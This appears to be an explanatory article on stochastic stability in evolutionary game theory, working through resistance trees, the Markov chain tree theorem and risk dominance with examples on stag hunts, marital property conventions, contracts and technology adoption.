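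If the two exponents are equal, both conventions are stochastically stable, and the constants determine the share of time spent in each. For a regular perturbation, the stationary distribution always converges as the mistake rate goes to zero. The limit is one of the stationary distributions of the mistake-free process, which may have infinitely many, as in the driving game. Either all states in a recurrent class are stochastically stable or none are. In the driving game with m = s = 1, all four states are stochastically stable, including both collisions.

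### Conventions still come and go

The mistake rate goes to zero only as a mathematical limit. In any actual population it is fixed and positive, so mistakes never stop. If they did, the villages would keep whichever convention they next settled into, and that would again depend on chance and the starting point.

A population in a stochastically stable convention therefore does not follow it perfectly. With four rounds in memory and two roles, the chance that a record contains no mistakes is (1 − ε)⁸, which is about 92 per cent at ε = 0.01 but 43 per cent at ε = 0.1. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm computed the long-run behaviour of 100 people who play a stag hunt with the same two-thirds threshold and revise their choices one at a time. A person who revises picks an action at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses a best reply. The population spends nearly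 all its time in states where 88 to 100 people hunt hare. A few people usually hunt stag, but too few to make stag a best reply for anyone else.

The population eventually moves away from the hare convention too, because, as Sandholm points out, such a process visits every state infinitely often. It typically stays near one convention for a long time, then jumps suddenly to another and stays there for a long time. A stochastically stable convention is one that the population keeps returning to and spends a lot of time in.

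### One shock or many

In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability because the test for evolutionary stability allows for only one disturbance. They also distinguished their concept from an attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system returns to after a small push.

In a larger version of the hunting example, hunters remember the last thirty rounds (m = 30) and each samples ten of them (s = 10). A hunter now goes for the stag only if at least seven of the ten sampled rounds show a stag. The stag and hare conventions are equally secure against one isolated mistake, because it changes nobody's best reply and drops out of memory after thirty rounds.

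But further mistakes can occur before the first one drops out of the record. Under the stag convention, four mistaken choices of hare in a village's record are enough to make hare the best reply to some samples, whereas under the hare convention it takes seven mistaken choices of stag to make stag the best reply to some samples. If ε is 0.05, a village makes four or more mistakes in thirty rounds about 6 per cent of the time, and seven or more about 0.06 per cent of the time. A switch also requires a hunter to sample enough of these mistakes, but it becomes possible about a hundred times as often under the stag convention.

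Foster and Young added the shocks to the behaviour of the population as a whole. In the two 1993 models, the shocks affect individual decisions instead, so resistance can be measured by counting people's mistakes. Blume contrasts these shocks with an older use of mistakes in game theory, in which players choose equilibrium strategies that would still make sense if others might make mistakes. Players only imagine those mistakes, whereas in Young's model they actually make them, and this moves the population from one convention to another.

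### The long run comes first

Stochastic stability involves two limits, and their order matters. First, time goes to infinity at a fixed mistake rate, which gives the stationary distribution. Then the mistake rate goes to zero. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) contrasts this with the test for evolutionary stability, which first makes the population very large and then lets time run on.

If we let the mistake rate go to zero before letting time go to infinity, the outcome would again depend on the starting point. Suppose a population starts in convention B from the table above, which it leaves with probability ε² per round. At ε = 0.1, it is almost certain to have left B at least once within 1,000 rounds. At ε = 0.001, the chance that it has left is about 0.1 per cent, even though in the long run it will spend 99.9 per cent of its time in A. For any fixed number of rounds, a small enough mistake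 rate makes it almost certain that the population is still in the convention it started in. Taking the limits in the original order gives each convention's share of time over an endless history, but not how long a population takes to move from one convention to another.

The size of the population can matter in a similar way. Sandholm gives an example, based on work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, in which people tend to copy others who do well instead of choosing best replies. The game has two actions, and in its only equilibrium two thirds of the population choose the second. With 10,000 people and a mistake rate of 0.1, the population stays close to a mix in which 63 per cent choose the second. With 100 people and a mistake rate of one in ten million, it spends most of its time with everyone choosing the same action, which is not an equilibrium. In a small population, one action eventually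 disappears by chance, and nobody can copy it again until someone chooses it by mistake.

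## How do resistance trees find the long-run outcome?

If a population has only two conventions, comparing how many mistakes it takes to leave each one is enough to find the stochastically stable one. With three or more conventions, this comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose a population has conventions A, B and C, and moving between them takes the following numbers of mistakes.

| | to A | to B | to C |
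|---|---|---|---|
| **from A** | – | 3 | 3 |
| **from B** | 5 | – | 1 |
| **from C** | 5 | 1 | – |

When mistakes are rare, the population spends little of its time in A in the long run, even though A is the hardest convention to leave. It takes three mistakes to get from A to B or C, and only one to get from B to C or back. A population that leaves B or C almost always moves to the other of the two, because reaching A from either takes five mistakes. If each move had a probability of exactly ε raised to the number of mistakes, the population would spend only about half a per cent of its time in A at ε = 0.1.

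The calculation therefore has to take in all the routes between conventions, including indirect ones. Young's method does this with rooted trees.

### The procedure

A tree rooted at a recurrent class is a set of arrows between classes. Every class except the root has exactly one arrow leaving it, and following the arrows from any class leads to the root. The method has five steps.

1. Find the recurrent classes of the mistake-free process.
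2. For each pair of classes, find the least resistance of any path from the first to the second, and do the same in the other direction.
3. For each class, list all the trees rooted there.
4. Add up the resistances of the arrows in each tree. The smallest total among the trees rooted at a class is that class's stochastic potential.
5. Choose the class with the smallest stochastic potential, or all of them if several tie.

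Young proved in 1993 that, for any regular perturbation, the stochastically stable states are exactly those in the recurrent classes with the smallest stochastic potential.

In the example above, each convention is the root of three trees. For A, both B and C can point to A, which gives a total resistance of 5 + 5 = 10. Or B can point to C and C to A, which gives 1 + 5 = 6. In the third tree, C points to B and B to A, and the total is also 6. The stochastic potential of A is the lowest of these totals, 6. For B, the tree with the lowest total has A and C both pointing to B, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. The potential of C is also 4, so B and C are stochastically stable and A is not.

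The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had already used trees in this way to study systems under small random disturbances. Betz and Le Roux quote Young describing his theorem as "a finite version" of Freidlin and Wentzell's results. Kandori, Mailath and Rob drew on the same mathematics in their 1993 paper.

### Property in marriage

In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young works through an example about who controls a married couple's property. In eighteenth-century Britain, people expected a wife to hand control of her property to her husband. In Young's example, a man and a woman who might marry each propose one of three arrangements: she owns everything, they own it jointly, or he owns everything. If their proposals match, they marry on those terms. If not, both get nothing. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

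| | He proposes "she owns" | He proposes "joint" | He proposes "he owns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She proposes "she owns"** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **She proposes "joint"** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **She proposes "he owns"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Each of the three arrangements the couple can agree on is a strict equilibrium and can become a convention. To find the resistances, suppose the convention is that women own the property, but a share p of the women in a man's sample have proposed joint ownership by mistake. His expected payoff is then 1 × (1 − p) from proposing "she owns" and 3p from proposing "joint". Proposing "joint" is a best reply when 3p is at least 1 − p, or when p is at least 1/4.

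Men's mistakes could also lead women to switch, but women have more to lose. A woman would propose joint ownership only if 3p were at least 5(1 − p), which requires that at least five eighths of the men in her sample proposed it. It takes fewer mistakes by women to make men switch, so the move has a weight of 1/4.

The same calculation works for any game in which players get something when they agree and nothing when they do not. If a player gets a(i) under convention i and a(j) under convention j, that player is willing to switch from i to j once the share of the other side proposing j reaches

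a(i) / (a(i) + a(j)).

The weight from i to j is the smaller of the two players' values. Multiplying it by the sample size s and rounding up gives the number of mistakes needed, provided the memory is long enough. The players in this paper see everyone's proposals from the previous period, and sometimes repeat their own last choice. But Young explains that if they see only a sample, the resistances are the same with the sample size in place of the population size.

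The three conventions are W (the woman owns), J (joint ownership) and M (the man owns). With s = 24, all the weights give whole numbers of mistakes.

| Move | Share that makes her switch | Share that makes him switch | Weight | Mistakes if s = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W → J | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 6 |
| W → M | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4 |
| J → W | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 9 |
| J → M | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 9 |
| M → J | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 6 |
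| M → W | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4 |

Each convention is the root of three trees, which makes nine in all.

| Root | Arrows | Total weight | Mistakes if s = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | W → J, M → J | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 12 |
| J | W → M, M → J | 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 | 10 |
| J | M → W, W → J | 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 | 10 |
| W | J → W, M → W | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 | 13 |
| W | J → M, M → W | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 | 13 |
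| W | M → J, J → W | 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 | 15 |
| M | J → M, W → M | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 | 13 |
| M | J → W, W → M | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 | 13 |
| M | W → J, J → M | 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 | 15 |

Joint ownership (J) is the stochastically stable convention because it has the lowest stochastic potential, 5/12 against 13/24 for each of the others. The trees rooted at J with the least total resistance are indirect, going from one form of sole ownership to the other and then to J. When women own everything, men would gain more from owning everything themselves (M) than from sharing, so it takes fewer mistakes to tip them towards M than towards J.

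A convention that gives one side very little is easy to dislodge, because that side needs little reason to try something else. This is also the intuition behind Young's more general result about contracts. But the mistakes that dislodge the convention come from the side that benefits from it. Women have to propose joint ownership by mistake before men find it worth proposing. Under uniform mistakes, women are as likely to make this mistake as any other, even though they have the most to lose.

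Joint ownership doesn't need to be worth 3 to each partner to win. Suppose it is worth x, with x between 1 and 5. Moving from W or M to J then has a weight of 1/(1 + x), and moving from J to either of them has a weight of x/(x + 5). The cheapest tree rooted at J costs 1/6 + 1/(1 + x), and the cheapest tree rooted at W or M costs 1/6 + x/(x + 5). Joint ownership therefore wins if

1/(1 + x) < x/(x + 5), or x + 5 < x + x², or x > √5.

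The square root of 5 is about 2.24, so joint ownership is still stochastically stable if managing property jointly is a nuisance and x is only 2.5. The couple then gets 5 in total from sharing, compared with 6 from either form of sole ownership. Young warns against taking the result too literally because the model is so simple.

Because mistakes come in whole numbers, rounding can produce ties when samples are small. With s = 5, the move from W to J takes 5/4 mistakes and the move from J to W takes 15/8, and both round up to two. All three conventions then have the same stochastic potential. The same happens with s = 1 and s = 2, but with any other sample size joint ownership is the only convention selected. In Young's version, the population size matters instead of the sample size, and he deals with rounding by calling an equilibrium stable if the process selects it for infinitely many population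 sizes.

Young also extends the weights to games with n players, each from a different group, who get nothing unless they all agree. A player's share then becomes

a(i)^η / (a(i)^η + a(j)^η), where η = 1/(n − 1).

With n players, a player needs all n − 1 others to propose j, so the chance of agreement is a product of n − 1 shares. If the player prefers j, the fewest mistakes are needed when they are spread equally across the other groups. Suppose a player gets a payoff of 1 under the current convention and would get 4 under another. With two players, it is enough for one fifth of the other group to propose the better convention. With three players, a third of each of the other two groups must propose it.

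### Why the cheapest tree wins

Young's theorem rests on an exact formula for the long-run probabilities of a Markov chain, known as the Markov chain tree theorem. It applies to any chain with finitely many states that can get from every state to every other. The trees here connect single states instead of recurrent classes. For each tree, multiply the transition probabilities of all its arrows. Let T(x) be the sum of these products over all trees rooted at state x. The long-run probability of x is

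μ(x) = T(x) / (sum of T(y) over all states y).

A village that switches from stag to hare with probability a and from hare to stag with probability b has only one tree for each root. The tree rooted at stag is the arrow from hare to stag, so T(stag) = b, and likewise T(hare) = a. The formula gives stag a probability of b/(a + b), the same answer as balancing the flows.

Pitman and Tang (2016), in *Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant*, give a three-sentence proof of the theorem that is due to Wentzell and Freidlin. It shows that another step of the chain leaves the numbers T(x) unchanged, so that for every state x,

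T(x) = sum over all states y of T(y) × p(y, x),

where p(y, x) is the probability of moving from y to x.

To see why, take any tree rooted at y and add an arrow from y to x. Every state now has exactly one arrow leaving it, and the arrows form exactly one loop, which passes through x. (If y is x, the loop is a single arrow from x to itself.) The product of the probabilities on these arrows is the tree's product times p(y, x). Adding up these products for every y and every tree rooted at y gives the right-hand side of the equation.

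Taking a tree rooted at x and adding an arrow from x to any state also produces the same diagrams. The probabilities of all the moves from x add up to one, so the products of these diagrams add up to T(x), which is the left-hand side.

Each diagram with a single loop through x appears exactly once in each sum. Removing the arrow that enters x along the loop recovers the tree from the first construction, and removing the arrow that leaves x recovers the tree from the second. The two sums therefore contain the same products and are equal. Dividing each T(x) by the total over all states gives probabilities that form the chain's only stationary distribution.

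Several people found this theorem independently. Freidlin and Wentzell used it as a lemma in their study of random disturbances, and Kohler and Vollmerhaus found it while working on biological systems. Betz and Le Roux note that Young's proof relied on Kohler and Vollmerhaus's paper.

In a regular perturbation, each possible transition has a probability close to c × ε^r when ε is small, where r is its resistance. The product of the probabilities in a tree is therefore close to a constant times ε raised to the tree's total resistance. T(x) is a sum of these products. They are all positive, so none cancel, and as ε shrinks, those with the lowest power of ε become far larger than the rest. The states whose trees have the lowest total resistance across all states therefore keep a positive share of the time, while the shares of the others go to zero.

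In the marriage example with s = 24, suppose for simplicity that each move between conventions has a probability of exactly ε raised to the number of mistakes. Then

- T(J) = 2ε¹⁰ + ε¹²,
- T(W) = T(M) = 2ε¹³ + ε¹⁵.

At a mistake rate of ε = 0.1, the two trees rooted at J with the lowest resistance together contribute 200 times as much as the third. The odds of J against W are 1/ε³, or 1,000 to one, and the population spends 99.8 per cent of its time with joint ownership. These figures omit constant factors, which can matter a great deal when the mistake rate is this high.

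### From single states to recurrent classes

Applying the tree theorem directly is impractical even for the hill and valley villages. With 256 states, the number of trees rooted at each state has 612 digits. But the mistake-free process has only two recurrent classes, all stags and all hares, so Young's procedure requires only one tree for each. The tree rooted at hare has resistance 1 and the tree rooted at stag has resistance 2, so hare hunting is again the long-run outcome.

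The shortcut works because transitions that need no mistakes have no resistance. Suppose x and y belong to the same recurrent class, and start with the tree of states rooted at x that has the least total resistance. The process can move from x to y without mistakes, so adding that path to the tree adds no resistance. We then remove the old arrows out of y and the other states on the path. This makes a tree rooted at y with no more total resistance than the original. The same exchange works from y to x, so the least total resistance is the same for every state in a recurrent class.

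A state outside every recurrent class can never have the smallest total resistance. One such state is a record of hare hunting with one stray stag in it. Any tree rooted there must include an arrow out of the hare convention, which takes a mistake and so has positive resistance. The process can return from this state to the hare convention without a mistake, so we can add that zero-resistance path and remove the arrow out of the convention. This gives a tree rooted at the hare convention with a smaller total resistance.

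The least total resistance is the same for trees of recurrent classes as for trees of states, even though paths between classes can overlap. When two paths share a stretch, a tree of states counts its resistance once and a tree of classes counts it twice. But from the state where the paths meet, the mistake-free process leads to some recurrent class with zero resistance. All but one of the paths can end at that class instead of continuing, so at most one has to include the shared stretch.

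### When there are too many trees to list

With n recurrent classes, each class is the root of nⁿ⁻² trees (Cayley's formula), so listing them by hand soon becomes impractical as n grows.

| Recurrent classes | Trees per root | Trees in all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 125 | 625 |
| 10 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 20 | about 2.6 × 10²³ | about 5.2 × 10²⁴ |

Computer scientists have algorithms that find the tree with the lowest total resistance without listing the others. A well-known one from the 1960s, by Chu and Liu and independently by Jack Edmonds, starts by choosing the lowest-resistance arrow out of every class except the root. If these arrows form a tree, that tree has the lowest total resistance. If some of them form a loop, the algorithm treats the classes in the loop as a single class and finds the lowest-resistance way out of it.

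For joint ownership, the lowest-weight exit from W leads to M and the lowest-weight exit from M leads back to W, each with a weight of 1/6. To break this loop, one of the two arrows must point to J instead, which adds 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. The total is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 5/12, which matches the full list.

According to Betz and Le Roux, the time to find the tree with the least total resistance grows with the square of n for one root and with the cube of n for all the roots. When n is 20, the cube is 8,000, which is a small number of steps for a computer.

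Finding the recurrent classes and the resistances between them can still be a lot of work. Wicks and Greenwald called Young's procedure "unwieldy" in 2005 and said it was not in widespread use. It also doesn't give the share of time the population spends in each stochastically stable state when there are several. One could compute the stationary distribution for smaller and smaller values of ε, but rounding errors can make it appear to approach the wrong limit. Wicks and Greenwald's algorithm calculates the limit exactly. It sets the mistake rate to zero, finds groups of states that it can merge, and keeps track of how the long-run probability divides among the merged states. It then repeats this on the smaller chain until only one state is left.

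Glenn Ellison's simpler test, which compares how hard a convention is to leave with how hard it is to reach, can sometimes identify the long-run outcome. Another shortcut is to add up the lowest exit resistance of every class except the root, because no tree with that root can have a lower total. If, for each class, all exits have the same resistance, this sum is the exact resistance of every tree with that root, and the class that is hardest to leave is the long-run outcome.

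### A learning model from 2025

This shortcut solves the model in Yang and Wu's *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025). Each player has a belief about how the others play and usually chooses actions that do well against it. Players occasionally test their beliefs against what the others have done. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes may still try a new one, and is more likely to do so when dissatisfied. In the simplest version, a player with payoff u does this with probability ξᵘ, where ξ is a small number that has the same role as the mistake rate. At ξ = 0.1, this probability is one in a thousand for a player with a payoff of 3 and one in ten thousand for a player with a payoff of 4.

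Yang and Wu follow Young's procedure, first showing that the model is a regular perturbation. When ξ is zero, tests make no errors and satisfied players never experiment, so the process comes to rest only when everyone's belief is close to what the others do. Each such state is a recurrent class by itself, and the players in it are close to a Nash equilibrium.

The resistance of leaving one of these states is the payoff of the least satisfied player, who is the most likely to experiment. Suppose this player adopts a badly wrong belief and changes behaviour as a result. The other players' beliefs about this player are then wrong too. All the beliefs fail their next tests, so everyone draws a new one, and the players can then reach any other equilibrium without further resistance. (This requires that a sufficiently disruptive belief exists, which Yang and Wu show is a mild assumption.) The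 resistance therefore depends only on the equilibrium the players leave.

All trees with the same root then have the same total resistance, which is the sum of the resistances to leaving each of the other equilibria. The total is smallest when the root is the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, which is the one whose least satisfied player has the highest payoff.

Yang and Wu's example is a stag hunt in which hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting stag pays 4 if both do it and 0 otherwise. There is also an equilibrium in which both hunters randomise and earn 3 each on average. If we treat these three equilibria as the only recurrent classes, the trees have the following totals.

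| Root | Cost of leaving it | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both randomise | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The players therefore hunt stag most of the time. Adaptive play with uniform mistakes selects hare in the same game, because dislodging the stag convention takes hares in only a quarter of a hunter's sample, while dislodging the hare convention takes stags in three quarters. Both models use the same tree method, but the resistances in Young's depend on how many mistakes it takes to change a best reply, while those in Yang and Wu's depend on how satisfied the players are.

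A player in Yang and Wu's model can also influence the outcome by being harder to satisfy. Suppose a couple can meet at the opera, which gives her a payoff of 2 and him 1, or at the football, which gives her 1 and him 2. The less satisfied partner gets 1 either way, so both equilibria are stochastically stable. But if he experiments as though each of his payoffs were 0.1 lower, the resistance to leaving the opera falls to 0.9, while the resistance to leaving the football stays at 1 because she is still the less satisfied partner there. Football, which he prefers, becomes the only stochastically stable outcome.

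## Which convention wins in a coordination game?

When mistakes are uniform and a game has only two conventions, the one that takes more mistakes to leave wins. Young showed in 1993 that in games with two players and two actions each, this convention is essentially always the risk-dominant equilibrium.

### Ten mistakes against twenty

Suppose the hill and valley hunters remember ninety rounds (m = 90) and each samples thirty (s = 30). A hunter who sees more than twenty stags hunts stag, and one who sees fewer than twenty hunts hare. At exactly twenty, stag and hare are equally good, and the hunter may hunt either.

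Suppose the hunters are in the stag convention, and then ten hill hunters in a row hunt hare by mistake. A valley hunter whose sample includes all ten sees twenty stags and ten hares, and may hunt hare without making a mistake. If later hunters happen to draw the right samples, hare hunting can then spread through both records with no further mistakes.

Nine mistakes would not be enough, because every sample would still contain at least 21 stags. Splitting ten mistakes between the villages would not help either, because each hunter samples only the other village's record. The resistance from stag to hare is therefore ten.

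Moving from the hare convention to the stag convention has a resistance of twenty, because hunters must choose stag by mistake twenty times before anyone has reason to hunt it. Hare hunting is the stochastically stable convention, even though every hunter gets 2 from it and would get 4 from the stag convention.

These numbers come from what a hunter loses by leaving each equilibrium alone. Call the loss u at equilibrium A and v at equilibrium B. If a share p of a player's sample shows B, then switching from A to B gains v with probability p and loses u with probability 1 − p. Switching is a best reply once vp is at least u(1 − p), which means

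p ≥ u / (u + v).

For leaving stag this is 1/(1 + 2), a third of the sample, and for leaving hare it is two thirds.

When the two roles have different payoffs, each has its own threshold. Let α be the share of B that makes the row player switch from A to B, and β the share that makes the column player switch. Whichever role gives way more easily determines the resistance, so moving from A to B takes a share min(α, β). Moving back takes the smaller of 1 − α and 1 − β, which is 1 − max(α, β). Convention A is harder to leave if

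min(α, β) > 1 − max(α, β), or α + β > 1.

Now write the row player's losses as u₁ and v₁ and the column player's as u₂ and v₂. The condition α + β > 1 says that u₁/(u₁ + v₁) is greater than v₂/(u₂ + v₂), and multiplying out leaves

u₁u₂ > v₁v₂.

This is the definition of risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten proposed comparing the products of losses as a principle for rational players who are unsure what others will do. In Young's model, the same comparison follows from counting mistakes in a population where nobody reasons about equilibria.

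The word "essentially" is needed because rounding can produce ties when samples are small. For instance, if each hunter samples a single round, one mistake can overturn either convention, so both are stochastically stable.

### The same answer from a different model

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, independently reached the same result for symmetric games. Their model has a single population with no separate roles and no memory beyond the last period. The state is the number of people using one of the two actions. Each period has two phases, and Mailath later illustrated them with workers who choose high or low effort. In the learning phase, at least some workers switch to whichever action did better against last period's population. In the experimentation phase, each worker independently switches action with probability ε.

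The simplest version is small enough to solve exactly. Take a village of ten hunters who all choose a best reply to what the whole village did last year, before any of them experiment. After each learning phase the village is unanimous, so the process has only two states, and the two-thirds threshold determines when it moves between them. A village hunting stag switches to hare if at least four hunters experiment in the same year. A village hunting hare switches to stag if at least seven do. At ε = 0.1 the binomial formula gives

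- a probability of about 1.3 per cent a year of leaving stag,
- a probability of about 0.0009 per cent a year of leaving hare.

If we balance the flows as before, we find that the village hunts stag in about 0.07 per cent of years. So in this case hare hunting dominates even at a mistake rate of 10 per cent, not just as the rate approaches zero.

The two models differ in when mistakes must occur and how many are needed. In this village, all four hunters must experiment in the same year, because the next learning phase undoes any smaller number of mistakes. In adaptive play with s = 10, it also takes four mistakes to make hare a best reply, but they can be spread over as many rounds as the memory holds. The required number is a share of the whole population in the village model and a share of the sample in adaptive play. A town of a thousand hunters who all observe one another therefore needs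 more than three hundred simultaneous mistakes to leave the stag convention, whereas hunters who sample ten rounds need only four, however large the town is.

In the single-population model, the same convention is selected whether everyone adjusts at once or only a few people do. With two actions, the possible states lie on a line divided by one threshold. Under any rule that makes the currently better action more common, the population moves to the end of the line on its side of the threshold. The risk dominant convention is selected because its side is longer. Mailath points out that this holds only for symmetric games with two actions. With three or more actions, a population can leave a convention in several directions, and the details of learning matter.

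A model with a single population also cannot represent a game whose equilibria require two sides to behave differently. When two people meet at a door and one must yield, a convention that buyers yield to sellers works only if each person knows which role they have. Young's model can handle such games because it keeps a separate record for each role.

*Building Stable Conventions* reports that, under uniform mistakes, the two-action result also holds when people play only with their neighbours on a network, whatever the network's structure.

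### An action that is best whenever half the others use it

In some games with many actions, we can find the selected convention without listing trees. An action is half-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least half of the others use it, no matter what the rest do. In a game with two actions, this is the same as being risk dominant. Opolot (2016), in *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks*, credits Toshimasa Maruta with extending the selection result to half-dominant actions in symmetric games, and Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, extended it to games in general.

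Players have no reason to leave the half-dominant convention, H, while at least half of every sample still shows it, so leaving H requires mistakes in more than half of a sample. Mistakes in half of a sample are enough to reach H from any other convention. Any tree rooted at another convention, J, can therefore be turned into a tree rooted at H by removing the arrow that leaves H, which requires mistakes in more than half of a sample, and adding an arrow from J to H, which requires mistakes in at most half. The new tree requires fewer mistakes in total, so H has the lowest stochastic potential, apart from ties that rounding can produce in small samples.

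In one example, two workers each choose low, medium or high effort, and their output depends on whoever works less. The table gives the payoff to the worker choosing the row.

| | Other: low | Other: medium | Other: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **High** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

All three effort levels can be conventions, and both workers are better off at each higher level. But low effort is half-dominant, so it is the best choice when half the others make low effort, whatever the rest do. If the rest make high effort, low effort yields a payoff of 4, medium 3.5 and high 3. The order is the same if the rest make medium effort. In this game, mistakes in a third of a sample are enough to lower effort by a level, but raising it by a level takes mistakes in two thirds. The population therefore spends most of its time at the low-effort convention, even though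 it is the worst of the three for everyone.

The result is the opposite if all players have the same payoffs and get nothing when they fail to coordinate. Kandori and Rob (1995), in *Evolution of Equilibria in the Long-Run*, developed a general algorithm for games with many actions and showed that in such pure coordination games, the long-run outcome is the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Half-dominance explains why. If at least half the others use an action worth 5 when both players choose it, its expected payoff is at least 2.5, while that of any alternative worth 4 is at most 2.

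When players sample many past rounds, even a slight payoff advantage decides which convention wins. If one convention is worth 5 and another 4.9, players leave the better one when mistakes make up at least 5/9.9 of their sample, or about 50.5 per cent, and the worse one when mistakes make up about 49.5 per cent. In a sample of a hundred rounds, that is 51 mistakes against 50. In a sample of eleven, both numbers round up to six, so the process favours neither convention.

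Kandori and Rob's result relies on the two sides having the same payoffs. When each side does better under a different convention, the comparison is harder, and the risk-dominant convention may not win.

### How a third convention can change the winner

Many games have no half-dominant action. A natural substitute is to compare conventions two at a time and pick the one that risk-dominates each of the others. Opolot calls such an action globally pairwise risk dominant. This property is weaker than half-dominance because it involves only beliefs that mix two actions.

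Young gives an example in which this test fails. An outcome worth 6 to each side has the lowest stochastic potential, but another, worth 4 to one side and 10 to the other, is risk dominant. The calculation below shows how that can happen, using Young's two outcomes and a third, worth 20 and 1, added for illustration.

Suppose a client and a builder each propose one of three standard contracts, and do no business unless they propose the same one. The payoffs, with the client's first, are (6, 6) for A, (4, 10) for B and (20, 1) for C. Each side loses its whole payoff by deviating alone, so the contract with the larger product of payoffs risk-dominates the other in any pair. The products are 36 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, so B risk-dominates both A and C.

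The weight formula from the marriage example gives the following resistances, as shares of a sample.

| Move | Share of builders that makes clients switch | Share of clients that makes builders switch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3/5 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| A → C | 3/13 | 6/7 | 3/13 |
| B → A | 2/5 | 5/8 | 2/5 |
| B → C | 1/6 | 10/11 | 1/6 |
| C → A | 10/13 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| C → B | 5/6 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

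If A and B were the only contracts, B would win, because leaving B for A takes a share of 2/5 and leaving A for B takes only 3/8. With C available, these are the trees with the lowest total resistance.

| Root | Arrows | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | B → C, C → A | 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 0.310 |
| B | A → C, C → B | 3/13 + 1/11 ≈ 0.322 |
| C | A → C, B → C | 3/13 + 1/6 ≈ 0.397 |

Contract A is the stochastically stable convention.

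Convention C makes it easier to get from B to A, because the population can move to C first. Clients get only 4 under B and would get 20 under C, so they switch once a sixth of the builders in their samples have proposed C by mistake. Builders get only 1 under C, so they then switch to A as soon as a seventh of clients propose it. The two shares add up to about 0.310, less than the 0.4 needed to go from B to A directly. Going through C also makes it easier to get from A to B, but by less, because clients who get 6 under A need to see more proposals of C before they switch than clients who get 4 under B.

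The population seldom follows C in the long run, yet removing C would change the winner from A to B. B would also win if C were worth 30 to clients instead of 20, because the lowest-resistance trees would have a total resistance of about 0.261 for A and 0.258 for B. At 30, clients are almost as easy to draw away from A as from B, so the winner depends on how easily builders leave C, and they leave it more readily for B.

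The margin between A and B is small, so it shows up only when the sample is fairly large. With a sample size of s = 42, the tree for A requires 13 mistakes and the tree for B requires 14. With s = 30, both require ten.

The proof for half-dominant actions fails here because leaving B takes too few mistakes. In a symmetric game with two actions, both sides have the same threshold, so leaving the risk dominant convention always takes mistakes in more than half of a sample. When payoffs differ between the roles, the side that gains less from the convention switches after fewer mistakes. B has the largest product of payoffs, but clients will abandon it for C when mistakes make up only a sixth of their sample.

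### Circles and dominated actions

In symmetric games, pairwise comparisons may produce no winner. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, describe a choice between three technologies, such as Windows, OSX and Linux, in which users of different systems are not equally compatible. Suppose two Windows users get 11 each when they meet, two users of either other system get 10 each, and a mismatch gives one user 2 and the other −2. The table gives the payoff to the person choosing the row.

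| | Other: Windows | Other: OSX | Other: Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windows** | 11 | −2 | 2 |
| **OSX** | 2 | 10 | −2 |
| **Linux** | −2 | 2 | 10 |

A Windows user loses 9 by switching to OSX on their own, and an OSX user loses 12 by switching to Windows on their own, so OSX risk-dominates Windows. By the same calculation, Linux risk-dominates OSX (a loss of 12 for leaving Linux against 8 for leaving OSX) and Windows risk-dominates Linux (13 for leaving Windows against 8 for leaving Linux), so no system risk-dominates both of the others.

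The trees still determine the long-run outcome. The easiest way out of Windows is to OSX, which takes a share of 9/21, or about 0.43. The easiest way out of OSX is to Linux, at 0.40, and the easiest way out of Linux is to Windows, at about 0.38. These three arrows form a loop, and removing any one of them leaves the tree with the lowest total share for the system where that arrow started. Removing the arrow with the largest share, from Windows to OSX, gives the lowest total overall, so Windows is the long-run outcome even though OSX risk-dominates it.

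This game satisfies the marginal bandwagon property, which Kandori and Rob introduced in a 1998 paper on technology choice. The property holds when any action i has a larger advantage over any other action j if the other player chooses i than if the other player chooses some third action. Here, Windows is better than OSX by 9 against a Windows user but by only 4 against a Linux user. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that, under this condition, the most likely way out of a convention when mistakes are rare is for players to repeat the same mistake. This leaves far fewer paths to check, because mixtures of different mistakes can be ignored. Their main interest is in logit choice, but they note that the argument also works for uniform mistakes.

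According to Opolot, the 1998 paper also showed that if a game has both this property and the total bandwagon property, an action that risk-dominates every other one is the long-run outcome. The total bandwagon property means that the best reply to a population is always an action that someone in it is already using.

Without such conditions, the result can depend on strictly dominated actions, which no sensible person would choose because another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Opolot cites work by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong showing that, for a given model of mistakes, adding suitable actions of this kind can make any outcome stochastically stable.

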